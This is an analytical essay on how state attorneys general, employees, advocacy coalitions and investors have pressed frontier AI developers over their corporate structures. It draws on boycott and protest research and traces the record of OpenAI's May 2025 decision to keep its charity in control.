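# How Public Pressure Has Shaped the Corporate Governance of AI Developers

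## How AI developers are governed and who can press for change

Corporate governance is the set of rules that determines who appoints a company's directors, what the directors must consider when making decisions, and who can sue them. At most companies it interests few people besides shareholders, but the governance of frontier AI developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) has drawn wider interest. Some of these developers have said publicly that their products could one day do enormous harm, and OpenAI and Anthropic wrote unusual promises about the public good into their founding documents. Current and former employees, researchers and advocacy groups have since tried to hold the companies to those promises or secure stronger ones.

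How much people can achieve by pressing an AI developer for change depends a good deal on what kind of organization it is. A state official can sue a charity that breaks its promises, but if a company does the same and one shareholder holds most of the votes, there may be nobody to complain to.

### Four forms of control

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, legally a charity. It had no owners, and its directors had to put its stated purpose first. In the podcast interview *Page Hedley and Gad Weiss on OpenAI’s Latest Corporate Governance Pivot* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues, 2025), Gad Weiss, a fellow in law and business at New York University, explained why that was hard to sustain. Building advanced AI takes a great deal of money and very sought-after people. Startup investors expect most of their bets to fail, so they want a chance at huge gains from the few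 that succeed, while employees want shares that could make them rich. A pure nonprofit can't offer either without complicated workarounds.

In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary under its charity. Investors' returns were capped, at 100 times their stake for the earliest investors, and any profit above the cap belonged to the charity. The subsidiary's operating agreement put the mission ahead of profit, and the charity had sole authority to run the business. Microsoft invested $1 billion at first and more than $13 billion by 2024 without getting a seat on the charity's board, according to a scholar of nonprofit accountability in Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties*.

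The third version of OpenAI's structure dates from October 28, 2025, when the company completed a recapitalization, exchanging existing claims on the company for new shares. The charity became the OpenAI Foundation. The business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation (PBC), which is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. The recapitalization also removed the caps on investors' returns. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation holds 26% of the business, Microsoft holds roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors hold 47%. The Foundation appoints every director of the business and can replace them at any time.

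At OpenAI, the power to choose directors does not go with the shares. The 26% therefore doesn't support the conclusion of the scholar in Business Standard that the charity gave up nearly three-quarters of its control. On paper, the charity still controls the business, in the sense that it appoints and can remove the directors. The same essay objects more convincingly that nearly the same people sit on both boards and so would have to supervise themselves. At closing, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety and security committee, also sat on the board of the business; OpenAI promised that a second Foundation director would leave the business's board within a year. Not for Private Gain, a campaign that former OpenAI employees joined, reads the final terms as giving the Foundation the sole right to hire directors but a "non-exclusive" right to fire them, so someone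 else might be able to remove a director whom the charity wants to keep.

Anthropic, which seven co-founders started in 2021, is a public benefit corporation (PBC). No charity controls it, but it has a Long-Term Benefit Trust that elects some of its directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who have no financial interest in the company and hold a special Class T stock that lets them elect and remove those directors. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the original design, in which the trustees would elect one of five directors, then two, then three. Anthropic announced that trust-appointed directors became a majority when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, joined the board. The trust elected four of seven directors by the time the company listed on the Nasdaq in November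 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

The trustees share power with the founders, who hold a single share carrying 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. Ordinary stockholders have the other 49.9%, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains. The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves; NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that they would have to act through the directors they elect. The trust's control of the board also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which excuses it from having an independent nominating committee. Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

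Google bought DeepMind, then a small London laboratory, in 2014. Google DeepMind is now a subsidiary of Alphabet, Google's parent company, whose board has the final say over it. No charity or trust oversees it. Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company* notes that Google gave its founders supervoting shares, which carry extra votes, before it went public, but that other shareholders could still sue in Delaware or sell their shares. Anyone who wants to change how DeepMind is run has to influence Alphabet, a very large company for which DeepMind is one business among many.

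xAI is the simplest case. Elon Musk founded it in 2023 as a PBC in Nevada and dropped that status in May 2024, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which relayed a CNBC report. The change drew so little notice that a year later OpenAI, defending its own plans, still listed xAI among the laboratories that used the PBC form. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026 and went public that June, as Engadget's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026) recounts, and the AI business has changed its name twice since, most recently to SpaceX Super Intelligence. Musk held roughly 85% of SpaceX's votes at the time of the offering. Texas law lets the company block suits by shareholders who together own less than 3% of its stock, and an arbitration clause stops them from banding together in a class action. Ann Lipton, a law professor at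 the University of Colorado, told Mint that SpaceX was "closing off every possible avenue" of shareholder influence.

Formal control can also fail when someone tests it. In November 2023, the board of OpenAI's charity used its legal right to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees and outside partners revolted, and the board backed down. Weiss concluded that investors and Altman would hold some control over OpenAI however its documents were drafted. This is both discouraging and hopeful for campaigners, because a legal right may prove worthless when exercised, but people with no legal rights may still have leverage, the ability to make refusing a demand worse for a company than granting it.

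### Why charities answer to attorneys general

A charity must use its money and property for its purpose. Donors gave them for that purpose and cannot expect a return, and no shareholder has a claim on what is left over. The same restriction applies when a charity wants to convert into another kind of organization. Its directors are still running a charity when they decide on the conversion, so their decision must serve the charity's purpose.

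People disagree about when a charity may hand over its business. One view is that it may do so for a fair price, because it can then spend the money on good works. Page Hedley, who co-wrote the Not for Private Gain letter and is therefore a party to the dispute, told Frazier and colleagues that the test should be whether the new structure advances the charity's purpose, not whether the price is fair. The two tests may well give the same answer for a hospital, but a charity founded to steer a technology could sell at full value and lose its ability to steer it. Nonprofits have converted before. When Health Net, a Californian nonprofit health plan, became a for-profit insurer in 1992, regulators made it transfer 80% of its equity to a health foundation, which ended up with majority control.

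In the United States, enforcing a charity's purpose falls to the state attorney general (AG), a state's chief legal officer, who can investigate a charity and take it to court if its directors abandon that purpose. This role matters when a charity's mission is to benefit "all of humanity", because its beneficiaries are unlikely to sue. OpenAI answers to two AGs because it is a Delaware corporation with its headquarters in California. By its own account, it completed its recapitalization only after nearly a year of talks with both offices. California's AG set out the terms on which he would not object in a signed memorandum of understanding (MOU).

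Attorneys general also enforce consumer law, which applies even to companies that aren't tied to a charity. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used this power in November 2026 to sue OpenAI over its safety practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). An attorney general can therefore enforce consumer law against Anthropic, Google and xAI too, but lacks the special authority to examine whether those companies are following their missions.

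Public benefit corporation (PBC) status does not fill the gap. Hedley said that only shareholders, not attorneys general, can sue a PBC for neglecting its public purpose, and that no PBC has ever been held accountable for doing so. He is arguing for a position, but his reasoning is hard to fault, because shareholders have little reason to sue a company for favoring them too much. The essay in Business Standard adds that the board itself decides how to weigh the competing interests.

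Ordinary citizens usually can't sue instead because they lack standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim. Courts generally require plaintiffs to show that they were injured themselves, and disappointment with a charity doesn't meet that test because anyone could feel it. Charity law is stricter still. It treats the attorney general as the public's representative, partly to protect charities from lawsuits by everyone who disagrees about their mission, and it allows only narrow exceptions for others to sue, such as the charity's own directors.

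Even a co-founder may fail to win the state's support. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued it in 2024 and asked California's attorney general to join him. The attorney general's office declined in April 2025, saying Musk had not shown how his suit served the public interest, according to PYMNTS's *California Declines to Back Elon Musk's Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. The office also worried that he wanted the charity's assets for himself, since a group he led had just bid $97 billion for OpenAI. The attorney general kept his power to review OpenAI's restructuring.

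Organizations sometimes sue over losses they say they have suffered themselves. In November 2026 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Musk's company under California's unfair competition law, asking a judge to halt the development of new models. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports their claim that the companies' conduct forced them to divert resources from other work. It is not yet clear whether a court will accept this as a loss. For most critics of OpenAI, the practical course has been to persuade the two officials who unquestionably have the power to act.

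### Who presses, and with what

Current staff can withhold their labor. A credible threat to quit unless a decision changes worries an AI company more than it would most employers, because its staff are hard to replace and rivals want to hire them. But staff can use this leverage for any purpose. In November 2023, OpenAI employees used it to help reverse the nonprofit board's decision to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman.

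Former employees can no longer withhold their labor, but they know what managers promised, what managers said in meetings, and which safeguards lapsed. This makes their criticism hard to dismiss, so a company may try to bind them with a non-disparagement clause, a contract term that forbids them to criticize it. Several former employees signed the Not for Private Gain letter alongside academics and researchers.

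Outside researchers can give or deny an AI developer the legitimacy it needs for governments and recruits to believe what it says about itself. They also propose reforms. Fan and Nguyen, two law professors, argue in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* that corporate law should be changed to require AI startups to have a safety committee on the board.

Advocacy groups do much of the preparatory legal work. In April 2025 a coalition led by the San Francisco Foundation, a grant-making charity, petitioned California Attorney General Rob Bonta, arguing that OpenAI "has failed to protect its charitable assets", as TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* reports. Such a petition gives a busy public office a legal argument and makes inaction harder to explain. Labor groups can add members who vote. Californians and Delawareans elect their attorneys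 general, so an official who ignores a large coalition takes some political risk. Shareholders' votes give less leverage, given who holds the majority at Anthropic and SpaceX.

Rivals have the money and lawyers to press for change, and Musk also has a co-founder's knowledge of OpenAI's early years. But rivals have an obvious competitive motive, which the company they challenge will often point out.

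Investors can withhold money, which AI developers need most, but they are not public critics. In late 2024, they gave OpenAI $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt unless the company converted to a more conventional business, a change that campaigners opposed throughout.

### Levels of outcome and the test of influence

"The company changed" can mean almost anything, so it helps to sort outcomes into five levels:

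1. Changed wording: the company rewrites a mission statement, a charter or a public commitment.
2. Changed policy: it adopts or drops a rule that its managers could reverse next month.
3. Changed board: different people sit as directors, or new seats appear.
4. Changed legal control: the power to appoint and remove directors moves, or stays put when the company had planned to move it.
5. Enforceable duty: someone outside the company gains the power to hold it to a promise in court or by official order.

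Strictly speaking, a governance change alters who controls a company, what its directors must weigh, or what outsiders can enforce against it. Changes to wording or policy usually do not meet that definition. The levels rank outcomes by how hard they are to undo, so a modest policy may still do more good in a given year than a new share class. Becoming a public benefit corporation (PBC) changes what directors must weigh, but it does not reach the fifth level by itself, because only shareholders can enforce that duty and a company can drop the status with a filing, as xAI did.

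Showing that pressure caused a change is harder than showing that the change happened. The evidence is stronger if the demand came before the change, the change matches the demand, the decision-makers cited the demand in their own records, and no other cause explains the change just as well.

The first question quickly rules out some claims. For example, Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust on its own initiative, so campaigners cannot take credit for it. The second rules out claims of victory by a campaign that made ten demands and won only a weakened version of one.

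Records of a decision can be hard to interpret. When OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control, it said it had decided after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. This counts as evidence that both groups influenced the decision, but OpenAI didn't say which mattered more, and a company has reasons to credit the community rather than admit that an official with subpoena power pressured it. Signed agreements, board minutes and sworn testimony are better evidence than announcements, but boards rarely publish their minutes, so the lack of any record mentioning a campaign doesn't prove that it had no effect.

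Most claims are weakest on the last question. An attorney general may have been looking into the matter before the first letter arrived. Investors may have wanted the same result for their own reasons, or managers may have feared losing staff to a competitor. Sometimes a campaign works through one of these other causes, for instance by giving an attorney general an argument. The campaign then deserves part of the credit if there is some sign that the attorney general used the argument.

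## What studies of corporate campaigns in other industries found

There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, and people have been pressing them for change for only a few years, so it is hard to distinguish what a campaign achieved from what would have happened anyway. Other industries offer hundreds of cases, which economists and sociologists have used to work out when a company gives in to its critics and to measure how much the criticism harms it.

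### Exit, voice and the cost of refusing

The economist Albert Hirschman introduced the basic terms in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with an organization can leave it (exit) or complain and try to change it (voice). A customer exits by buying elsewhere, an employee by resigning. Exit hurts the organization, but managers who see sales fall may never learn which policy drove people away. People who complain explain their grievance, but if they do nothing else, managers can ignore them without consequence.

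Most critics of AI developers can speak out (voice) but have very little ability to withdraw their labor or money (exit). Someone who has never worked for OpenAI or paid for its products has nothing to withdraw, and former employees have already left. Current employees can both speak out and leave, and they combine the two when they threaten to quit.

Baron and Diermeier (2005), in *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy*, built a bargaining model of how a company weighs such threats. A campaigner makes the company an offer in three parts: a demand, a reward for meeting it and a harm for refusing it. The company compares its profits either way and concedes if

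π(x₁) + r ≥ π(x₀) − h

Here x₀ is what the company does now, x₁ is what the campaigner wants it to do, and π is the profit from each. The company concedes if the profit it would lose by conceding, π(x₀) − π(x₁), is no greater than the reward r plus the harm h.

Besides lost sales, Baron and Diermeier count as harm damage to a company's reputation, students who obstruct its recruiting, unwelcome attention from politicians, and uncertainty that makes capital more expensive. Rewards tend to be modest, such as public praise or a believable promise to leave the company alone. Because the threatened harm may never happen, the company should consider the expected harm, which is the harm multiplied by its probability.

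An example with invented numbers shows how much timing can matter. Suppose a company is restructuring, and a coalition wants it to leave a charity in charge of the new business. If the company agrees, investors will pay $400 million less for their shares. If it refuses, there is a 25% chance that a regulator will take up the coalition's complaint and delay the restructuring by six months, which would cost the company $200 million in fees and lost time. Ending the dispute is worth $10 million to the company. If the company also has a financing deadline, a six-month delay would lose it a further $3 billion in funding benefits.

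| Invented figures, in $ million | No deadline | Financing deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of conceding | 400 | 400 |
| Loss if the regulator delays the deal | 200 | 3,200 |
| Expected harm of refusing, at a 25% chance | 50 | 800 |
| Reward for conceding | 10 | 10 |
| Expected harm plus reward | 60 | 810 |
| Decision | Refuse | Concede |

The coalition in the right-hand column is no bigger and has no better an argument, but it would win even if the chance of a delay were only one in eight.

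OpenAI was working to a financing deadline of this kind in 2025. Such a deadline strengthens demands to change the terms of a deal but weakens demands to call it off. If the coalition in the example demanded that the company abandon the restructuring, conceding would itself forfeit the $3 billion, far more than the $810 million at stake in refusing, so the company would hold out.

Baron and Diermeier liken a campaign to extortion, because the company ends up worse off than if nobody had targeted it. Companies therefore have a reason to look unyielding. In a version of the model with simple cost curves, the harm a campaigner threatens rises with p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that the target is the kind of company that gives in. A company with an 80% chance of yielding faces four times the threat of one with a 50% chance. A board might sensibly refuse a cheap demand today to avoid inviting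 expensive ones next year. The one-off inequality doesn't account for those future demands.

The reward motivates a company only if it believes that the campaign will stop. A single organization can promise that, but a loose coalition of former employees, charities and academics mostly can't, because no member can bind the others. For such a coalition, r is close to zero, so nearly all of the company's incentive to concede must come from the threat of harm.

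Campaigners often can't do that harm themselves, so they look for someone who can. The Rainforest Action Network, an environmental group, wanted timber companies to stop logging old-growth forests. Timber companies sell to other businesses and have little public image to protect, so the group campaigned against their customers. Kinko's quickly agreed to stop buying old-growth products. Home Depot followed, and Lowe's agreed before the group had run any advertisements against it. Boise Cascade, a timber company that now faced losing part of its market, stopped logging in old-growth forests.

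Baron and Diermeier call this "private politics", as opposed to lobbying legislatures, agencies and courts. They wrote when many activists had given up on government as too slow and too easy for companies to block. OpenAI's critics had good reason to return to public officials, because the company's charitable status gave two attorneys general power over it that no official had over a timber company.

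A company that gives in to a campaign may also want its rivals to do the same, so that it isn't left at a disadvantage. When Citigroup accepted the Rainforest Action Network's terms on lending, its chief executive, Charles Prince, offered to call Bank of America and JP Morgan Chase, the group's next targets, and urge them to make similar changes. AI developers compete at least as hard as banks do, so how much a developer loses by conceding depends partly on whether a campaigner or a regulator can make the same demand of all of them.

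### What boycotts win and what they cost

Brayden King, a sociologist at Northwestern University, produced the best-known measurements of when campaigns succeed. His 2008 study examined which corporate boycotts win concessions. According to his summary in *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King 2011), companies were most likely to give in when a boycott attracted a great deal of media attention, and the effect was stronger if the company's reputation had recently declined. He concluded that boycotts work mainly by damaging reputations.

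King's 2011 study measured how far boycotts from 1990 to 2005 lowered share prices and how much national coverage they received. Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011) reports that the sample was 133 boycotts of 177 companies, and that five national newspapers had covered the boycotts. About 25% of the boycotts won a concession. Share prices fell by an average of 0.5% after the announcement and by a further 0.7% for each day of national coverage.

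A success rate of one in four is higher than most people would guess, but it counts small concessions the same as large ones. In 2001 Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition boycotted Toyota over an advertisement that he said reinforced racial stereotypes. Toyota withdrew the advertisement, which cost it little, and also announced a 35% increase in its budget for spending with minority businesses. Neither change affected who controlled Toyota. The boycott studies mostly concern changes in wording and policy, which are easier to win than changes in control.

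King found that boycotts drew more press coverage when they involved established organizations, public demonstrations or celebrity endorsements, but none of these affected the initial fall in the target's share price. The target's own characteristics mattered more. Large companies were more vulnerable, while companies with spare resources were less so. A good reputation protected a company at first but later attracted more press coverage. Companies that ranked high on *Fortune* magazine's list of the most admired received 4.4 times as much coverage as unranked ones, according to the Kellogg School.

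Boycotts usually threaten sales less than the word suggests. People tend to keep buying what they usually buy, and those who join a boycott may never have been customers. In Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?*, a 2017 interview, King gives the example of animal-rights activists boycotting KFC. Some boycotts have reduced sales, however. Chavis and Leslie (2006), in *Consumer Boycotts*, estimated that Americans angry at France's opposition to the Iraq war cut weekly sales of French wine by 26% at the boycott's peak and by 13% over six months. Stanford sociologist Sarah Soule (2021), in *Do Social Movements Improve Corporate Behaviors?*, cites a 4.7% fall in sales after the anti-sweatshop campaigns of the 1990s and $50 million in lost sales for Fruit of the Loom in 2009. She was arguing the "yes" side of a debate, though, and had good reason to choose striking cases. Wine and T-shirts are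 also easy to replace, which may not be true of software that a business has built its work around.

If a campaign mainly threatens a company's reputation, the company can try to repair its reputation without meeting the campaign's demands or even acknowledging the complaint. McDonnell and King (2013), in *Keeping up Appearances*, studied 221 boycotts and found that companies responded with more "prosocial claims", meaning publicity about their good works. The increase was larger when the boycott received more coverage. Even sincere claims count as victories for a campaign only if they match something it asked for.

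### Protests and share prices

In an earlier study, King and Soule looked at protests more broadly. They examined 342 protests against publicly traded companies that the *New York Times* reported between 1962 and 1990, using an event study, a method from finance for isolating the effect of a piece of news. They estimated how each company's shares normally moved with the market, using the 239 trading days before the period around each protest. They then added up the daily differences between actual and expected returns during that period. From 20 days before a protest to five days after it, shares returned an average of 1.03% less than expected. King and Soule put this at about 70% of the effect of a corporate acquisition.

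Some of those companies had also announced earnings, layoffs or lawsuits in the same weeks. When King and Soule excluded them, 274 protests remained and the average shortfall was 0.40%. That is still statistically significant, but it is less than half the original figure, so the protests probably did not cause the whole 1%. Results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of nearly nine percentage points, so the average is a poor guide to what will happen to any one company.

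In King and Soule's regression on 255 protests, stock returns were about four percentage points lower for protests about labor issues and about five and a half points lower for protests about consumer issues, other things being equal. Each extra paragraph of coverage in the *New York Times* was associated with returns a further tenth of a point lower. The number of marchers and the number of sponsoring organizations made no detectable difference. King and Soule argue that investors worry more when a protest suggests trouble with the workers and customers a company depends on than when it expresses a moral objection from people the company doesn't depend on.

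Companies that were already often in the news suffered less from a protest, presumably because investors had little left to learn about them. OpenAI is in the news every day. It also had no publicly traded shares when it was negotiating its restructuring, so a protest could not lower its share price. Campaigners had to look instead for an effect on investors' funding terms, researchers' willingness to work there and the attitude of the officials reviewing its plans.

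### The trouble with studying chosen targets

Campaigners choose targets they think they can beat, and the model predicts that they start a campaign only if they expect to gain from it. A 25% success rate among the companies they chose is therefore weak evidence of how likely a campaign is to succeed against a company they would normally leave alone.

A company's weakness may both attract a campaign and lead the company to concede. In 2005 the columnist Alan Murray attributed the Rainforest Action Network's success with the big banks to three years of financial scandal, which had left them without the courage or credibility to resist. If he was right, the scandals were partly responsible, and a study that recorded only the campaign and the outcome would overstate the activists' influence. The effect of media coverage is hard to isolate for a similar reason, since coverage may force a company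 to give in, but reporters may also write more about a boycott because the company is already wavering.

King and Soule tried to correct for selection. They estimated which companies were likely to attract protests, finding that these tended to be large and financially weak, and then adjusted the share-price results accordingly. The results barely changed, which suggests that differences between companies recorded in accounting data don't explain them. The adjustment can't rule out causes missing from such data, such as a quarrel on the board in the same month.

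Newspaper samples also leave out boycotts too obscure for a national paper, most of which probably failed, and threats that worked so quickly that no public campaign took place. Lowe's could easily have been one of these threats. The two omissions bias the success rate in opposite directions, and there is no good way to tell which bias is larger.

Experiments avoid the problem of selection but are less realistic. Baron, Neale and Rao combined a formal model with an online experiment in which companies faced one confrontational activist and one cooperative activist. The more harm the confrontational activist could do, the more companies offered in order to work with the cooperative one. Sociologists call this the radical flank effect. It is plausible for AI, where some groups negotiate over terms while others sue or demand a halt, but participants in an online experiment don't have to consider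 a charter, a board or billions of dollars of investors' money. The effect also makes it harder to assign credit, since the group that signs an agreement may owe its success to another group that the company would never meet.

### AI workers as a pressure group

Research on AI companies themselves is much thinner and focuses on staff. In *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), Haydn Belfield, then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, surveyed six years of activism by AI researchers and engineers and asked why it had achieved some notable successes. He drew on research into how workers organize and into epistemic communities, which are networks of experts whose shared knowledge and beliefs give them influence over policy. He attributed the successes to a coherent shared culture and strong bargaining power, which came from high demand for a limited supply of AI talent.

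This fits the concession inequality well. When staff are scarce, a company can have more to fear from a few hundred resignations than from a petition with a hundred thousand signatures. One resignation is only an inconvenience, and employees who disagree about what they want will not threaten to leave together, so the shared culture matters.

Neither condition is permanent, because bargaining power weakens if companies find more people who can do the work, and a shared culture can split as a company grows or as its staff come to hold valuable shares. Employees with shares can even use their leverage against a campaign if it threatens a deal that would make them rich. Belfield's evidence is also a survey of episodes from a period of intense hiring, which makes it hard to separate the effect of scarce talent from the effect of the cause employees campaigned for. He called the prospects for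 further activism uncertain.

Nataliya Nedzhvetskaya and JS Tan, in *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* (2021), examined what gives workers a claim to be heard. They divided the reporting of a harm into three steps: someone identifies it, someone with authority decides whether it counts, and the organization responds. Workers often see a problem first but have no say in the decision, and Nedzhvetskaya and Tan traced collective protests to disagreements over that process. They found that workers based their claims on their close knowledge of a system, their part in making it, or being subject to it themselves. Former employees keep their close knowledge after losing their bargaining power, so their testimony needs to be treated separately from staff letters.

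### The Blue Cross precedent

The conversion of Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer, resembles OpenAI's restructuring much more closely than the timber and tuna campaigns do. In 1993 Blue Cross moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint Health Networks, and sold about a fifth of the subsidiary on the stock market. Blue Cross remained a nonprofit and kept the other shares, so it argued at first that it had not converted and did not have to set aside anything for charity.

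Consumers Union and other consumer groups argued that the value of the business belonged to the public, because Blue Cross had built it as a nonprofit for a public purpose. They could not enforce that claim themselves, so they pressed it on state legislators and on the California Department of Corporations, which regulated health plans. The department had allowed the 1993 reorganization without a charitable payment, but it later insisted on one, and Blue Cross needed its approval to finish becoming a for-profit company. In 1996 the conversion endowed two new foundations, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation, with a total of more than $3 billion.

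Probably few boycotts have moved as much money as this campaign did. The consumer groups supplied an argument and kept the issue alive, and the department turned that argument into a condition of its consent. Blue Cross could have ignored the groups if it had not needed that consent. The department, in turn, might well have let its first decision stand if the groups had not pressed the issue.

The analogy with OpenAI fails because the two charities were giving up different things. Blue Cross's critics wanted fair value, and money was an adequate remedy because a foundation can spend it on Californians' health. Hedley's test looks to the charity's purpose, not the price. By that test, a similar settlement at OpenAI, which would have created a rich foundation and an independent business, would have been a defeat. WellPoint also had a market price, which helped officials judge what was fair,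 while OpenAI's value rested on private funding rounds and guesses about technology that did not yet exist. The department regulated Blue Cross as a health plan, whereas an attorney general who objected to OpenAI's plans might have had to fight the company in court.

### Predictions for the AI cases

The theory and the measurements suggest four conditions under which pressure on an AI developer should work better. Some have more support than others, and any of them could be wrong.

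Specific demands should succeed more often than vague ones. This prediction comes more from the model than from the statistics. A company can't estimate the cost of meeting an undefined demand or expect a reward for meeting it. A request to keep a charity's right to appoint directors, for example, should succeed more often than a request to act responsibly. The prediction would fail if companies granted broad appeals about as often as precise ones, or if precise demands succeeded only when they were very small.

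Campaigners should apply pressure while a decision is pending, because delay is expensive before a deal closes and the terms can still change. Afterwards the company has its money, and campaigners have to persuade it to undo something it has already done. If timing matters as much as the invented example suggests, a company would probably make most of its concessions shortly before closing and few later.

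A campaign is more likely to succeed when the company depends on the people pressing it, or on someone they can persuade. King and Soule's results for labor and consumer protests support this, as does Belfield's account of scarce talent. Staff will probably win more than outsiders, but less when their employer can replace them or when their own shares are at stake. A campaign against a small unit of a very rich company is likely to struggle, even with many supporters.

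Finally, success should depend on a regulator being able to block the company's plans. Blue Cross is the clearest case, but there is broader evidence. Wide-ranging campaigns against American companies in the 1990s and early 2000s did better when they targeted highly visible companies and had either supportive state action or heavy media scrutiny behind them. Publicity may therefore be enough to change a company's policies without the state's help, but changing who controls the company is a harder test. If an AI developer gave outsiders an enforceable say in how it is run when it had no pending approval and no official could block it, that would cast serious doubt on this prediction.

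## The record of OpenAI's reversal in May 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI published a plan to remove its business from its charity's control. On May 5, 2025 it announced that the charity would keep control. Consumer advocates, a rival company, labor groups, law professors and former employees had asked state officials to intervene, and one coalition has since claimed much of the credit. Most of the letters are public and dated, so readers can check what each group requested and whether it wrote early enough to have influenced the decision.

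### The complaints of 2024

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, complained more than eight months before Reuters reported the restructuring plan. In *Letter to California Attorney General on OpenAI's Nonprofit Status*, the group's president, Robert Weissman, asked Rob Bonta on January 9, 2024 to investigate whether OpenAI was still acting as a charity. His main evidence was the board's failed attempt to fire Sam Altman two months earlier, which made him suspect that the business now controlled the charity.

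If an investigation confirmed that, Weissman wanted Bonta to dissolve the charity and pass the value of its assets to foundations working on AI ethics and safety, much as California had done with Blue Cross. He also argued that the charity's interest was worth far more than its percentage of the business, because a buyer would gain the power to run OpenAI for profit and because the charity had a claim on all profits above the investors' caps.

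Weissman wrote again on March 5, this time to both Bonta and Christopher Lamerdin, a deputy attorney general. *Follow Up Letter to California Attorney General on OpenAI’s Nonprofit Status* added that Altman was the sole owner of the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund that OpenAI managed, and drew on the lawsuit Elon Musk had filed days before. Public Citizen pointed to the departure of OpenAI's safety leaders in a third letter, which accompanied its *California’s Attorney General Must Investigate OpenAI’s Non-Profit Status and Valuation*.

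In September 2024, Reuters reported that OpenAI planned to move control of its core business to a for-profit public benefit corporation (PBC). Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on October 9 "in reaction to news" of the plan, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Her office hired outside lawyers and the financial adviser Moelis & Company.

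California's investigation became visible on December 6, when Lamerdin wrote to OpenAI. According to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025), he asked how OpenAI planned to transfer assets out of the charity, what the restructuring would involve and what the assets were worth, and he wanted answers by January 8. His office described the inquiry as part of an ongoing investigation, so the investigation had begun before the letter.

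Meta, which builds competing AI models, wrote to Bonta six days later and urged him to stop the conversion. It warned of "seismic implications for Silicon Valley" if startups could enjoy a charity's tax status until they were ready to make money. The argument is reasonable, and Public Citizen had similar worries, but Meta stood to gain if a competitor had trouble raising money.

OpenAI published its own account of the plan on December 27. The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the charity would hold shares and pay for work in health care, education and science. The announcement did not mention AI safety among the charity's future causes. Tyler Whitmer, a litigator who founded the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, later said in *OpenAI*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode, that this omission struck him at the time, since the charity's whole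 mission was to ensure that advanced AI benefits humanity.

### Why OpenAI was in a hurry

OpenAI had already taken money on the understanding that it would restructure. The investors who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 reportedly gave it two years to do so, after which much of the money could turn into debt (Engadget, *Labor and nonprofit coalition calls on California AG to stop OpenAI*). In an April 2025 court filing, OpenAI said that investors in its latest rounds had insisted on terms that let some withhold promised money and others take theirs back with interest if it failed to "simplify its capital structure".

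The nearest deadline came with a $40 billion funding round led by the Japanese investment company SoftBank in March 2025. ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's business school, cited a New York Times report that SoftBank could cut the investment to $20 billion if OpenAI did not complete the restructuring by the end of the year. Missing the deadline could therefore have cost OpenAI up to $20 billion from a single round, compared with $3 billion in the previous section's invented example.

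This gave the attorneys general considerable leverage. Neither needed to be sure of winning in court, because a lawsuit still pending on December 31 would have done the damage. Charity cases about transactions of this size do not finish in a few months.

As worded, the investors' conditions concerned the capital structure and the completion of a restructuring. KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises* described SoftBank's condition more strongly, as OpenAI becoming a for-profit corporation, but a for-profit company controlled by a charity could meet even that condition. No public evidence shows that investors made their funding depend on removing the charity from control. OpenAI could therefore agree to leave the charity in control without losing the funding, provided it could offer ordinary shares.

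### Musk's bid and the California petition

A coalition of California foundations and nonprofits first approached Bonta on January 29, 2025. According to the San Francisco Foundation's *Coalition Requests Attorney General Action to Protect OpenAI’s Charitable Assets* (2025), the coalition asked for immediate legal action to protect assets that it said might be worth as much as $157 billion. Investors had valued the entire company at that amount the previous October, so it was a high estimate of the charity's share.

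In February a group led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the charity's interest in OpenAI. Reports in January had valued the stake the charity would receive in the restructuring at about $30 billion. Musk's offer made it awkward for an attorney general to approve a much lower figure.

A high bid is a reason to ask for a higher price, but it may also have given OpenAI a reason to keep the charity in control, because a charity that keeps control does not have to justify a sale price. Altman stressed that the new plan was "not a sale" when he announced the reversal. No public record shows that the directors reasoned this way, so the bid is only a possible influence.

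The coalition returned on April 9 with a formal petition. Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025) reported that the coalition had about 60 members and that the attorney general must respond to a petition of this kind. The San Francisco Foundation and LatinoProsperity led the group, which also included labor organizations such as the California Teamsters.

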